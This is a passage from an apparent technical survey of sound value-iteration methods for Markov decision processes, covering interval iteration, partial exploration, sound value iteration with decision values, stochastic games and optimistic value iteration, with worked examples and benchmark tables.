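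For minimal probabilities, Haddad and Monmege merge all end components other than the target into one state with value 0. They note that the usual search for states with probability 0 would also be enough. For maximal probabilities, they need the full collapse, which keeps a separate state for each component that has an exit.

A designer who wants to know whether some policy is safe therefore needs only the simpler preparation. Checking whether *every* policy is safe requires the collapse, because it depends on the maximal risk. Suppose an opponent or an unpredictable environment controls the robot. Its worst choice is the stairs, with a risk of 0.5, but without the collapse the upper bound on the maximal risk stays at 1. The tool then cannot certify a limit of 0.6, even though every policy meets it.

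### How fast the interval closes

After this preparation, the distance between the two vectors depends on how long runs can last. Let σ be the policy with the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ steps. Under σ, this probability is $x_k$. The upper value $y_k$ is the smallest probability, over all policies, of not reaching a zero-risk state within $k$ steps, so it is at most the probability of this event under σ. A run that has not reached a zero-risk state has either reached an unsafe state or is still unfinished. This gives

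$$y_k - x_k \;\le\; \text{probability that a run under } \sigma \text{ is unfinished after } k \text{ steps}.$$

The convergence-rate bound follows from bounding this probability. Haddad and Monmege arrange the states in layers. Layer 0 contains the states where runs finish. Each later layer contains the remaining states whose actions all have some chance of leading to an earlier layer. In the running example, $s_3$ and $s_4$ form layer 0, and $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are in layers 1, 2 and 3. The $I$ in their bound is the number of the last layer, here 3.

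With $\eta$ again the smallest non-zero transition probability, the interval is at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$ wide after $nI$ rounds, which gives the same bound on the number of rounds as for plain value iteration. The exponent $I$ affects this bound much more than ε does. Reducing the target width ε from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ only doubles the bound, while adding one more layer, reached with probability 0.01, multiplies it by more than 100.

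For the running example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the limit is about 41 million rounds, but the interval reaches width $\varepsilon$ after about 349,000. The limit is based on only a one-in-a-million chance of finishing in any three steps. The actual probability of going directly from $s_0$ to an exit is $0.01 \cdot 0.01 \cdot 0.4$, or 40 in a million, and the run can begin another attempt at almost every step.

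The limit mainly guarantees that the algorithm stops. Interval iteration does not need to know $I$ or $\eta$ while it runs, because it measures the distance between the two vectors directly and stops once this is small enough. To save time, Haddad and Monmege suggest first computing only the lower vector, then adding the theoretical error to get an upper vector, and continuing with both. At best this almost halves the work, but only if the theoretical error is already small. They also extend the approach to interval MDPs, where the transition probabilities are known only to lie within given ranges.

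### Exploring only the states that matter

Both vectors need an entry for every state, which is a problem when a model has too many states to store. Brázdil and colleagues use the bounds to decide which parts of the model to build. Their algorithm is a version of bounded real-time dynamic programming, a planning method from 2005.

To compute a maximal probability, the algorithm simulates a run from the initial state. In each state, it picks the action with the highest upper bound and then draws the next state. When the run ends, it goes back along the path and updates both bounds for each action it took. It repeats this until the two bounds at the initial state differ by less than ε. States it never visits keep the bounds 0 and 1, which are always correct.

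To minimize risk, the algorithm reverses the rule and picks the action with the lowest lower bound. In the running example with both actions, β leads directly to the unsafe state with probability 0.5, so its lower bound is at least 0.5 after the first run that uses it. The lower bound for α never exceeds 0.25, so the algorithm never picks β again. Even if β also led to a million other states, the algorithm would leave nearly all of them unexplored, because no policy that uses β could be the safest.

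End components can trap the simulation. In the robot's two rooms, walking back always has an upper bound of 1, so a simulated robot that follows the highest bound goes back and forth forever. The algorithm therefore interrupts the run after a certain number of steps, searches the states explored so far for end components and collapses any it finds. This is safe because states explored later cannot stop the agent from staying in such a set forever. Brázdil and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates with probability 1 on every finite MDP, and that its bounds are correct when it does.

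They compared it with PRISM on four models, trying three ways to choose the next state of a simulated run. The times for the largest version of each model, in seconds, were:

| Model | States | PRISM | Random, by probability | Widest interval first | Each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5.5 million | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| wlan | 5.0 million | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| firewire | 19.2 million | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
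| mer | 26.6 million | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 | 4.42 |

On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. PRISM used plain value iteration with the old stopping rule, and its time includes building the full model. Its results were accurate on these models, but only the new method guaranteed accuracy. For wlan, the new method's running time did not grow when the model went from 345,000 to 5 million states, because the additional states did not affect the answer.

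Rare events can slow the method down. The mer model has a parameter that makes some important states very unlikely. When the simulation drew the next state according to its probability, it took 67.3 seconds with the parameter set low and 10.9 seconds with it set high. The simulation reached the important states too rarely. This matters for safety because a system may become dangerous only after an unlikely failure. Going first to the state with the widest interval avoided the problem here, taking 2.41 and 2.84 seconds.

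Partial exploration helps when the best policies stay within a small part of the model, or when the rest is too unlikely to affect the result. Neither is true of the running example, where all states matter and a single simulated run under α takes 25,000 steps on average. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, the extended version from 2024, reports that in later evaluations the speed-up is several orders of magnitude on some families of models, while on others the algorithm has to explore practically everything. It is also a complete rewrite, partly because some proofs in the original paper were about slightly different algorithms from the ones it presented. The most serious error concerned a second algorithm from 2014, which learns from samples when the transition probabilities are unknown.

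### Errors on standard benchmarks

The early counterexamples were small models designed to make value iteration fail, so it was unclear how often it failed in practice. Haddad and Monmege did not test their algorithm on a large set of models. In 2017, Baier, Klein and colleagues added interval iteration to PRISM in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* and compared it with ordinary value iteration on 294 combinations of models and properties from PRISM's benchmark suite.

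They set ε to $10^{-6}$ and compared each result with the exact answer, where one was available, or otherwise with the result of interval iteration. With the absolute stopping rule, ordinary value iteration missed the requested accuracy in 67 cases, or 23%:

| Property | Cases | Error above $10^{-6}$ | Error above $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 184 | 34 | 0 |
| Expected rewards | 110 | 33 | 2 |

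Exact answers were available for 128 of the 294 cases, and interval iteration had the promised accuracy in all of them.

Most of the errors were small. The largest was in a model of a consensus protocol, where the exact expected number of steps is 3,267. Ordinary value iteration returned 3,266.9987 with the absolute rule and 3,262.69 with the relative rule. An engineer would hardly notice either error. No probability in the benchmark suite was off by more than 0.001.

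Value iteration made a much larger error on a model from outside the suite. Baier and colleagues were working on a simplified model of an error handler, a component that deals with faults in a computer system. Value iteration with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ returned a probability of 0.3286, while interval iteration returned 0.6871. Nobody had designed the model to expose flaws in the stopping rule. The benchmarks suggest that such large errors are uncommon, but a user who sees only 0.3286 can't tell whether it has one.

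### Starting bounds for expected rewards

Model checkers also compute expected rewards, such as the average time or energy a system uses before it finishes. The upper vector has no obvious starting value for these, because an expected reward can be arbitrarily large. Baier and colleagues assume that every policy is certain to finish, and obtain a starting value by counting visits.

Under a fixed policy, the expected reward is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the reward for each visit. Let $\zeta_s(t)$ be the expected number of visits to state $t$ in a run that starts in $s$. Then

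$$\zeta_s(t) = \frac{\text{probability of reaching } t \text{ from } s}{1 - \text{probability of returning to } t \text{ after leaving it}} .$$

The denominator is the chance that a visit to $t$ is the last one. If this chance is 0.1, a run that reaches $t$ visits it ten times on average. The numerator is at most 1, so the tool needs only a lower bound $d_t$ on the denominator to bound the expected number of visits from above by $1/d_t$.

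The better of the two methods for finding $d_t$ uses layers like those in the convergence proof. It starts with $d = 1$ at the final state and works outwards. For each action at $t$, it adds up the probabilities of moving to states in earlier layers. If the process could still return to $t$ from such a state $u$, the method multiplies the probability of moving to $u$ by $d_u$ before adding it. The smallest total is $d_t$.

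In the running example, suppose that every step costs 1 and that a run is finished when it reaches $s_3$ or $s_4$. With only the slow action, the method gives

$$d_{s_2} = 0.4, \qquad d_{s_1} = 0.01 \cdot 0.4 = 0.004, \qquad d_{s_0} = 0.01 \cdot 0.004 = 0.00004 .$$

The bounds on the number of visits are then 2.5, 250 and 25,000. They sum to 25,252.5, which is exactly the average length of a run from $s_0$. The simpler method uses only the size of each strongly connected component, its smallest transition probability and the chance of leaving it. This method gives a bound of 25,000 visits for each of the three states, or 75,000 steps in total.

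The simpler method can give far worse bounds on larger models. For about half of the benchmarks with expected rewards, its bound was too large to store as an ordinary floating-point number. Even the better method's bound was often too high by several orders of magnitude.

With expected rewards, a starting vector that is too high at every state can rise further at some states after a backup. In an example by Baier and colleagues, a state with a true value of 12 starts at 14 and goes up to 16. This can't happen with probabilities, because the upper vector starts at the largest possible value. Keeping the smaller of the old and new values at each state in the upper vector, and the larger in the lower vector, preserves both as valid bounds and prevents them from moving away from the true values.

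### What interval iteration costs

Baier and colleagues also measured how much longer interval iteration takes than ordinary value iteration. For expected rewards, it usually needed somewhat more rounds. The worst case was an increase from 5 rounds to 159, and all others stayed within a factor of about six. Each round updates both vectors, so it takes about twice as much arithmetic as a round of value iteration. Running time mostly increased modestly, and the largest relative increases occurred where value iteration had taken less than a second. For probabilities, the number of rounds increased even less, since the upper vector starts no higher than 1.

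Poor starting bounds for expected rewards increased the number of rounds less than proportionally. In the running example, each round removes a fixed fraction of the error, so making the initial error ten times as large adds about 58,000 rounds, whatever its original size. Baier and colleagues found that better starting bounds, sometimes smaller by several orders of magnitude, did not reduce the number of rounds by close to the same factor.

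They also reduced the work per round by dividing the model into its strongly connected parts. The algorithm begins with the parts closest to the end of a run and computes an interval for each state there. When it moves on to an earlier part, it uses the lower ends of these intervals for the lower vector and the upper ends for the upper vector, and it never updates the finished parts again. On many benchmarks, this cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more. It would not help with the running example, because $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ can all reach one another and so form a single part.

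In 2020, Mohagheghi and Salehi noted in *Accelerating Interval Iteration for Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes* that the standard algorithm keeps updating both vectors even when one has almost converged. On one version of the consensus model, it needed 38,600 rounds. To reduce this work, they proposed computing the lower vector first, using it to choose a starting point for the upper vector, and then checking that this starting point is an upper bound. This was faster in most of their experiments, although a poorly chosen starting point can increase the number of rounds.

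## Sound value iteration, 2018

Interval iteration has to start from an upper vector known to be high enough, and a good one is hard to find for expected rewards. Quatmann and Katoen designed sound value iteration to work without this starting vector. It derives both bounds from the iterations it has already done, and on some models the bounds meet after a few iterations.

### Splitting the risk after k steps

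The idea is easiest to see in a Markov chain, where the agent has no choice of action. As before, a graph search fixes the risk of some states at 0, and the unsafe states have risk 1. Call all other states undecided. For each undecided state $s$, the algorithm keeps two numbers:

- $x_k(s)$, the probability that a run from $s$ reaches an unsafe state within $k$ steps;
- $y_k(s)$, the probability that a run from $s$ is still in an undecided state after $k$ steps.

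A run that ends in disaster does so either within $k$ steps or later. In the second case it is in some undecided state $s'$ after $k$ steps, and still has the risk of $s'$ ahead of it. Writing $r(s)$ for the true risk, this gives

$$r(s) = x_k(s) + \sum_{s' \text{ undecided}} \Pr(\text{a run from } s \text{ is in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}) \cdot r(s').$$

The probabilities in the sum add up to $y_k(s)$. So if every undecided state has a risk between $\ell$ and $u$, then

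$$x_k(s) + y_k(s)\,\ell \;\le\; r(s) \;\le\; x_k(s) + y_k(s)\,u .$$

With $\ell = 0$ and $u = 1$, these are the bounds of interval iteration. Quatmann and Katoen showed how to compute tighter values of $\ell$ and $u$ from $x_k$ and $y_k$.

Let $m$ be the undecided state with the highest risk. No undecided state is riskier than $m$, so $r(m)$ can take the place of $u$. Applying the upper bound to $m$ itself gives

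$$r(m) \le x_k(m) + y_k(m)\,r(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(m) \le \frac{x_k(m)}{1-y_k(m)} .$$

The algorithm doesn't know which state is $m$, so it takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states. The same argument for the state with the lowest risk gives the smallest ratio as a lower bound. Together these steps prove Theorem 1 of the paper. If $y_k(s') < 1$ for every undecided state $s'$, then

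$$x_k(s) + y_k(s) \min_{s'} \frac{x_k(s')}{1-y_k(s')} \;\le\; r(s) \;\le\; x_k(s) + y_k(s) \max_{s'} \frac{x_k(s')}{1-y_k(s')} .$$

In the extended version of their 2025 conference paper *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger interpret the ratio as the sum of a geometric series. In the worst case, a run that is still undecided after $k$ steps is back in $m$ and faces the same odds again, so its total risk is $x_k + y_k x_k + y_k^2 x_k + \dots = x_k/(1-y_k)$. The ratio is also the share of finished runs that ended in disaster, since $1-y_k$ is the probability that a run has finished within $k$ steps. In effect, the algorithm assumes that unfinished runs will end in disaster at a rate between the lowest and highest such shares, and by the theorem this assumption is always correct.

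### The algorithm for Markov chains

Sound value iteration repeats this calculation for growing $k$:

1. Find the undecided states by searching the transition graph.
2. Set $x_0$ to 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Set $y_0$ to 1 at undecided states and 0 elsewhere.
3. In each round, replace the entries of both vectors at every undecided state by the averages over its next states.
4. Once $y_k$ is below 1 at every undecided state, compute all the ratios. Raise $\ell$ to the smallest ratio if that is an improvement, and lower $u$ to the largest ratio if that is one.
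5. Stop when $y_k \cdot (u - \ell)$ is below $2\varepsilon$ at the initial state, and return the midpoint of the two bounds there.

Plain value iteration also computes the first vector. Computing the second takes the same amount of work, so a round takes about as much work as a round of interval iteration, plus one pass over the states to find the ratios. The algorithm always terminates because $y_k$ tends to 0. The upper bound, here $x_k + y_k u$, is again the one to use for a safety limit. It is correct at every state, but a correct upper bound is not necessarily inductive.

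A user who already knows bounds can supply them as starting values of $\ell$ and $u$. Quatmann and Katoen note that, from the same starting bounds, the algorithm for Markov chains never needs more rounds than interval iteration. Both use the same formula, but the algorithm's $\ell$ is at least as high and its $u$ at least as low.

### Three rounds on the running example

In the five-state example with the slow action, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are undecided. A run from $s_0$ needs at least three steps to finish, so $y_k(s_0)$ is still 1 after two rounds and the algorithm has no ratio for $s_0$. After three rounds it has these values:

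| State | $x_3$ (unsafe) | $y_3$ (undecided) | $1-y_3$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0.00001 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 | 0.25 |
| $s_1$ | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| $s_2$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The smallest and largest ratios are equal, so $\ell = u = 0.25$. The risk at $s_0$ is exactly $0.00001 + 0.99996 \cdot 0.25 = 0.25$. Quatmann and Katoen do the same calculation for the safe finish and get a ratio of 0.75 at all three states. Interval iteration needed about 300,000 rounds.

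After three rounds, only 4 runs in 100,000 from $s_0$ have finished. Plain value iteration would report $x_3 = 0.00001$ as the risk. Sound value iteration divides $x_3$ by the share of runs that have finished, which gives the correct risk.

Azeem and colleagues give an even smaller example. A single undecided state returns to itself with probability 0.98 and moves to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.01 each. After one round, the ratio is $0.01/(1-0.98) = 0.5$, the exact value. By their count, interval iteration needs 682 rounds for a precision of $10^{-6}$, and sound value iteration needs one. Making the self-loop more likely increases the number of rounds for interval iteration but not for sound value iteration.

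In the Gauss-Seidel variant of value iteration, each update uses the new values of states updated earlier in the same round, so the order of updates can matter. Quatmann and Katoen prove that the ratios remain correct bounds if both vectors use the same order. The entries then count only steps to states not yet updated in that round. In the running example, the order $s_2$, $s_1$, $s_0$ produces all the values in the table in the first round.

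### When the gain vanishes

Sound value iteration does so well on the running example because the three undecided states have the same risk. Every run that finishes does so from $s_2$, with the same odds between disaster and safety wherever it started. If all undecided states share a risk $v$, the formula for $r(s)$ becomes $v = x_k(s) + y_k(s)\,v$, so every ratio is exactly $v$ as soon as it is defined, however long the runs last.

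When the risks differ, the gap $u - \ell$ between the two global bounds never falls below $D$, the difference between the highest and lowest true risks of the undecided states. This is because the largest ratio is at least the highest risk and the smallest ratio is at most the lowest. The algorithm therefore still depends on $y_k$ becoming small, as interval iteration does, but it can stop when $y_k \cdot D$ is below $2\varepsilon$, while interval iteration can stop only when $y_k$ itself is below $2\varepsilon$.

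Suppose we change the running example so that $s_1$ also leads straight to the unsafe state with probability 0.01 and returns to $s_0$ with probability 0.98. The risk is now 0.786 at $s_0$ and $s_1$ but 0.571 at $s_2$, so $D$ is 0.214. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, interval iteration needs about 95,000 rounds and sound value iteration needs about 84,000, only 12% fewer.

In chains like this one, where unfinished runs end at a steady rate, the number of rounds saved is roughly the average run length times $\ln(1/D)$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a difference of 0.5 between the risks saves about 5% of the rounds, and a difference of 0.01 saves about 35%. Higher accuracy shrinks the relative saving, because the total number of rounds grows but the number saved doesn't. In a model with one nearly hopeless state and one nearly safe state, $D$ is close to 1 and almost no rounds are saved.

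Another weakness of the global bounds, as Azeem and colleagues point out, is that the state with the least information determines them. If a single state has no chance of finishing within 1,000 steps, the algorithm has no ratio for it, and so cannot compute new bounds for any state until round 1,000 or later.

Processing the model in parts can help with both problems. Suppose we add a state $e$ to the original five-state example, where every run now starts and moves to the unsafe state or to $s_0$ with probability 0.5 each. The risk at $e$ is 0.625, so $D$ rises from 0 to 0.375, and the plain algorithm needs about 289,000 rounds. But no run returns to $e$, so an algorithm that works backwards through the strongly connected parts can solve $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ in three rounds and then update $e$ once. Quatmann and Katoen implemented such a variant. Azeem and colleagues warn that the standard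 way of working part by part can fail to terminate in practice. They propose running the algorithm once on the whole model but giving each part its own $\ell$ and $u$, taken only from states that the part can still reach. Neither approach helps with the modified example, where all undecided states can reach one another.

### Expected rewards without a starting bound

The same argument works for expected rewards if every run is certain to finish. Let $x_k(s)$ now be the expected reward that a run from $s$ collects within $k$ steps. The reward still to come is the expected reward of whichever undecided state the run is in after $k$ steps, so Theorem 1 holds with the new $x_k$ and the same $y_k$. Rewards may be negative.

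Sound value iteration gets a finite upper bound as soon as every $y_k$ is below 1, so it needs no separate analysis to find a starting bound. If each step in the running example costs 1, the three ratios after three rounds are 75,000 at $s_0$, 749 at $s_1$ and 5.5 at $s_2$. The average run length from $s_0$ is 25,252.5, so the first ratio is a correct upper bound but about three times too high.

The example is no longer favourable for this question. The average number of remaining steps is 25,252.5 from $s_0$ and 15,152.5 from $s_2$, so the two global bounds stay at least 10,100 steps apart. For an error below $10^{-6}$, sound value iteration needs about 564,000 rounds, while interval iteration needs about 587,000 when started from the better of Baier and colleagues' two bounds. The method's speed therefore depends on the property as much as on the model.

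### Choosing actions while the bounds move

In an MDP, the algorithm must also choose a policy, and the best choice depends on the bounds. For minimal risk, it picks the action in each state with the lowest average of $x_{k-1} + y_{k-1}\,\ell$ over the next states. For maximal risk, it picks the action with the highest average of $x_{k-1} + y_{k-1}\,u$. The $k$-step policy takes this action first and then follows the $(k-1)$-step policy from the previous round.

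This is not the policy that is best for $k$ steps, because an action with low near-term risk may leave the run undecided with a high remaining risk. The weight given to the undecided part depends on $\ell$ or $u$, which change from round to round.

An example by Azeem and colleagues shows what can go wrong. Read as a safety problem, it has one undecided state with two actions:

| Action | Unsafe | Back to the same state | Safe finish |
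|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| β | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Always choosing α gives a risk of $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$, and always choosing β gives 0.5, so the minimal risk is 0.5. The algorithm starts with the lower bound $\ell = 0$. Its estimates are then 0.4 for α and 0.5 for β, so it picks α. After one round, the ratio is $0.4/(1-0.4) = 2/3$. If the algorithm now raised $\ell$ to 2/3, $\ell$ would no longer be a valid lower bound, because β has a risk of only 0.5.

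The ratio is correct for an agent that always uses α, but the algorithm picked α only because $\ell$ was 0. For any $\ell$, the estimates are $0.4 + 0.4\,\ell$ for α and 0.5 for β. They are equal at $\ell = 0.25$, and above that β is the better action because its estimate is lower. So the algorithm may raise $\ell$ to at most 0.25.

Quatmann and Katoen call this threshold the decision value. Let $x_\alpha$ and $y_\alpha$ be the averages of $x_{k-1}$ and $y_{k-1}$ over the next states of the chosen action α, and $x_\beta$ and $y_\beta$ those of another action β. The estimates of the two actions are equal when the bound has the value

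$$d = \frac{x_\beta - x_\alpha}{y_\alpha - y_\beta} .$$

This value matters only if $y_\alpha > y_\beta$. Otherwise, a change in the bound moves the estimate of β at least as far as that of α. Raising $\ell$ then cannot make β better than α for minimal risk, and lowering $u$ cannot make it better for maximal risk, so α remains the right choice. The algorithm does not let $\ell$ rise above the smallest relevant decision value across all states for minimal risk, or let $u$ fall below the largest for maximal risk. It keeps each limit for all later rounds because the policy for $k$ steps still contains the choices of every earlier round.

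In the example, the cap has no drawback. With $\ell = 0.25$, the algorithm estimates 0.6 for α and 0.5 for β in the second round, so it switches to β. After that, no run is undecided, and both bounds equal 0.5.

For minimal risk, only the lower bound needs the cap. The agent can follow the $k$-step policy and restart it every $k$ steps, and the largest ratio bounds the risk of doing so. The minimal risk can't be higher than that bound. In the example, 2/3 is a correct upper bound after the first round. A designer who only wants to prove that some safe policy exists therefore doesn't need the decision value. Proving that every policy is safe requires an upper bound on maximal risk, and the decision value is essential for that bound.

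### An incorrect bound of 0.29

Quatmann and Katoen illustrate the danger with a maximal probability. Their MDP has three undecided states, here called $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ to keep them apart from the running example:

| From | Target | Undecided state | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0$, action α | 0 | $t_1$: 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $t_0$, action β | 0.3 | back to $t_0$: 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $t_1$ | 0.1 | $t_2$: 0.9 | 0 |
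| $t_2$ | 0.1 | none | 0.9 |

Always choosing β at $t_0$ reaches the target with probability $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, the maximum. Action α reaches it with probability only $0.8 \cdot 0.19 = 0.152$, though it looks promising at first because it keeps 80% of the runs undecided.

One correct upper bound is the highest that Theorem 1 gives for any policy. For this MDP, it is 0.8 after one step, from action α, and 0.5 after two steps, from choosing β twice. But value iteration can't compute this maximum by building on the previous round. After choosing α for one step, it can only add a new action before α. The two policies it can build this way have upper bounds of 0.29 and 0.44, both below the maximum of 0.5. To find the correct bound, it would have to store every policy that might become the best later.

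The decision value avoids this. In the first round the algorithm has no upper bound yet, so it chooses α, the action that keeps the most runs undecided. The estimates are $0.8\,u$ for α and $0.3 + 0.4\,u$ for β, so the decision value is $0.3/(0.8-0.4) = 0.75$. The largest ratio is 1, at $t_1$, so $u = 1$.

In the second round, α still has the higher estimate, 0.8 against 0.62. The ratios are now 0.29 at $t_0$, 0.19 at $t_1$ and 0.1 at $t_2$. Without the cap, the algorithm would lower $u$ to 0.29. With it, $u$ stops at 0.75. Two more rounds give the following bounds at $t_0$:

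| Round | Action at $t_0$ | $x_k(t_0)$ | $y_k(t_0)$ | $u$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | α | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.152 | 0.62 |
| 3 | β | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.75 | 0.361 | 0.548 |
| 4 | β | 0.433 | 0.115 | 0.75 | 0.444 | 0.519 |

The algorithm switches to β in the third round. The decision value from the first round still applies, so $u$ never falls below 0.75. The upper bound at $t_0$ nevertheless approaches 0.5, because $y_k$ shrinks to 40% of its previous value each round.

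If the target is the unsafe state, a bound of 0.29 would wrongly certify that every policy keeps the risk below 0.3, when one policy has a risk of 0.5. The mistake would be hard to notice because the algorithm would report 0.29 as a guaranteed bound.

The correctness proof in the 2018 paper had a gap. It requires the policy that the algorithm builds to be optimal for $x_k + y_k u$, even though $u$ has changed since it made its earlier choices. Azeem and colleagues point out that Quatmann and Katoen stated this requirement without proving it. They prove it by an induction of about two pages that relies on the decision value, and the algorithm did not have to change.

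### Why every run must finish

The algorithm for MDPs assumes that the model is contracting, meaning that every policy eventually leaves the undecided states with probability 1. Without this assumption, $y_k$ might never fall below 1. The same preparation as for interval iteration makes a model contracting. Computing minimal risk only requires finding the zero-risk states first, while computing maximal probabilities also requires collapsing end components.

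The robot that walks between rooms A and B shows what happens without the collapse. Walking back leaves every run undecided and has an estimate of 1, while taking the stairs has an estimate of 0.5. To maximise the robot's chance of a safe exit, the algorithm chooses walking back in every round, so $x_k$ stays at 0 and $y_k$ at 1 in both rooms, and the interval remains $[0, 1]$ forever. Interval iteration at least finds the correct lower bound of 0.5, because it chooses the best action for each of its vectors separately.

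### The measured gain

Quatmann and Katoen implemented their algorithm in Storm and tested it on 130 combinations of models and properties. These included all the Markov chains and MDPs of the PRISM benchmark suite, continuous-time models reduced to their underlying chains or MDPs, and some multi-objective problems. They set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ and compared their algorithm with interval iteration in the same tool. For both algorithms, they used the Gauss-Seidel variant and Baier and colleagues' starting bounds.

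Sound value iteration needed fewer rounds and less time on almost all models. It was about 20% faster on average, with the clearest gains on models that take many rounds. It remained competitive without starting bounds. The variant that works through the strongly connected components was the fastest of the sound methods, with running times close to those of plain value iteration with the old stopping rule.

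An average of 20% is small compared with the example where three rounds replace 300,000. It fits the estimate above, because realistic models usually contain undecided states with very different values, and in such models only a fraction of the rounds can be saved.

Quatmann and Katoen do not say on which models their method was slower. Azeem and colleagues found one such case with their own prototype, which they built as an extension of PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for games. They counted rounds and did not compare running times. Some of their results for MDPs were:

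| Model and property | States | Interval iteration | Sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf_correct_min | 670 | 215 | 22 |
| zeroconf_correct_max | 670 | 136 | 37 |
| consensus_disagree | 1,040 | 10,910 | 8,746 |
| consensus_c2 | 1,040 | 9,452 | 8,723 |
| wlan | 14,883 | 275 | 271 |
| csma_all_before_max | 1,038 | 16 | 16 |
| wlan_dl | 542,503 | 333 | 348 |

Sound value iteration loses on wlan_dl because the decision value capped the lower bound $\ell$ at 0 in round 79. After that $\ell$ could never rise, although the true value is 0.9998. With $\ell$ at 0 and $u$ near 1, sound value iteration has no advantage over interval iteration. It can even need slightly more rounds, because it derives both bounds from a single policy, while interval iteration optimises each bound separately. The guarantee that it never needs more rounds therefore holds for Markov chains but not for MDPs.

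### Games against an opponent

Azeem and colleagues extended sound value iteration to stochastic games, in which some states belong to a player who tries to reach the target and the others to an opponent who tries to prevent it. In a safety problem, the target is an unsafe state, and the agent could be the opponent, while a hostile environment tries to force the agent into that state. The player trying to reach the target chooses actions using $u$, the opponent chooses using $\ell$, and each bound has its own decision value.

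End components are harder to handle, because a tool can't simply collapse them in a game, where their states may have different values. If the opponent controls one of the states, it can prevent the first player from reaching the best exit. Interval iteration for games instead lowers the upper bound of the states in a component to the value of the best exit, a step called deflating. Sound value iteration can't do this because it has no separate upper bound for each state. It has only $x_k$, $y_k$ and a global $u$, and lowering $u$ for one component would make it wrong for states elsewhere.

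Forcing the first player to take the best exit does not work either. In one of Azeem and colleagues' examples, the player can move freely between two states, each with its own exit, and both have a true value of 0.5:

| Exit | Target | Still undecided | Estimate with $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the first state | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| from the second state | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first exit looks better, so the algorithm takes it. After this update, taking the same exit again has an estimate of only 5/9, which is below 0.6, so the algorithm switches to the second exit. In the first state, it now moves to the second state, where all runs were still undecided, and loses the progress it had made in the first. In the next round, the first exit looks better again. The two states alternate in having $y_k = 1$, and the global bounds never change.

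The solution has two parts. First, the algorithm finds the best exit of a component, removes the state with this exit, looks for smaller end components among the remaining states, and repeats the search in each of them. This gives every end component inside the original one its own exit. Second, a delay action keeps the old $x_k$ and $y_k$ at a state of the first player for one round whenever an update would raise the upper estimate there. In the example, this stops the first state's estimate from returning to 1. Azeem and colleagues prove that with both changes the bounds converge in every finite game.

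They compared the prototype with interval iteration on 40 game instances. Sound value iteration needed fewer rounds on 10, more on 10, and the same number on 20. It did best on a model based on Haddad and Monmege's chain, where it saved about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 rounds on successive instances. The estimate from the Markov chains predicts the same doubling for the original chain. Its undecided states have values from 0.25 to 0.75, so the saving is about $\ln 2$ times the average run length, which doubles with every state added on each side. For 21 states that is about 1,100 of 20,000 rounds, so the saving can keep doubling and still be only about 5% of the total. In the shorter conference version of the work, Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025) stress that their contribution is the proof and the treatment of end components, rather than a faster tool.

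## Optimistic value iteration and the choice of method in Storm, 2020 onwards

Ordinary value iteration usually stops close to the true value but gives no guarantee that it has. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) keeps the old algorithm and adds a proof at the end. It guesses an upper bound just above the result of value iteration, then tests whether the bound holds. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020, and the algorithm is now available in several tools.

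### Guess first, prove afterwards

For a required error of ε, optimistic value iteration works as follows:

1. Run ordinary value iteration from below until no value changes by more than a tolerance, which is ε at first. Call the result $v$.
2. Guess an upper vector $u$ by adding ε to every undecided entry of $v$, or by multiplying every entry by $1+\varepsilon$ if the required error is relative. Probabilities above 1 become 1.
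3. Apply the Bellman operator once to both vectors.
4. If no entry of $u$ rose, $u$ is an upper bound. Stop if the two vectors differ by at most 2ε at the initial state, and return the midpoint. Otherwise continue with both vectors, as in interval iteration.
5. If entries of $u$ rose and none fell, or if an entry of $u$ is now below the same entry of $v$, discard the guess. Set the tolerance to half the last change in $v$ and return to step 1.
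6. If some entries of $u$ rose and others fell, repeat step 3.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's implementation also abandons a guess if testing it takes more than ten times as many rounds as the preceding run of value iteration.

These details affect only the algorithm's speed. Guessing or tightening the tolerance differently would leave the accepted bounds just as trustworthy, because step 4 tests $u$ the same way however it was chosen.

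### Why the test proves an upper bound

The test in step 4 relies on a principle called Park induction. Let $B$ be the Bellman operator and suppose that $B(u) \le u$, so $u$ is an inductive upper bound. Ordinary value iteration starts from a vector $x_0$ with 1 at the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so $x_0 \le u$. Since $B$ is monotone,

$$x_1 = B(x_0) \;\le\; B(u) \;\le\; u .$$

The same argument gives $x_2 = B(x_1) \le B(u) \le u$, and likewise for every later round, so no vector that value iteration produces exceeds $u$. These vectors converge to the minimal risk $\beta^*$, so $\beta^* \le u$.

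The proof does not assume that the Bellman equation has a unique solution. Other solutions may lie above or below $u$, but value iteration from below converges to the least one. Interval iteration, by contrast, needs a unique solution.

Once $u$ passes the test, it also passes in later rounds. Applying $B$ to both sides of $B(u) \le u$ gives $B(B(u)) \le B(u)$, so $B(u)$ is inductive too. Anyone who receives the final $u$ can check it with one backup per state. Again, $u$ is the value to use for a safety limit.

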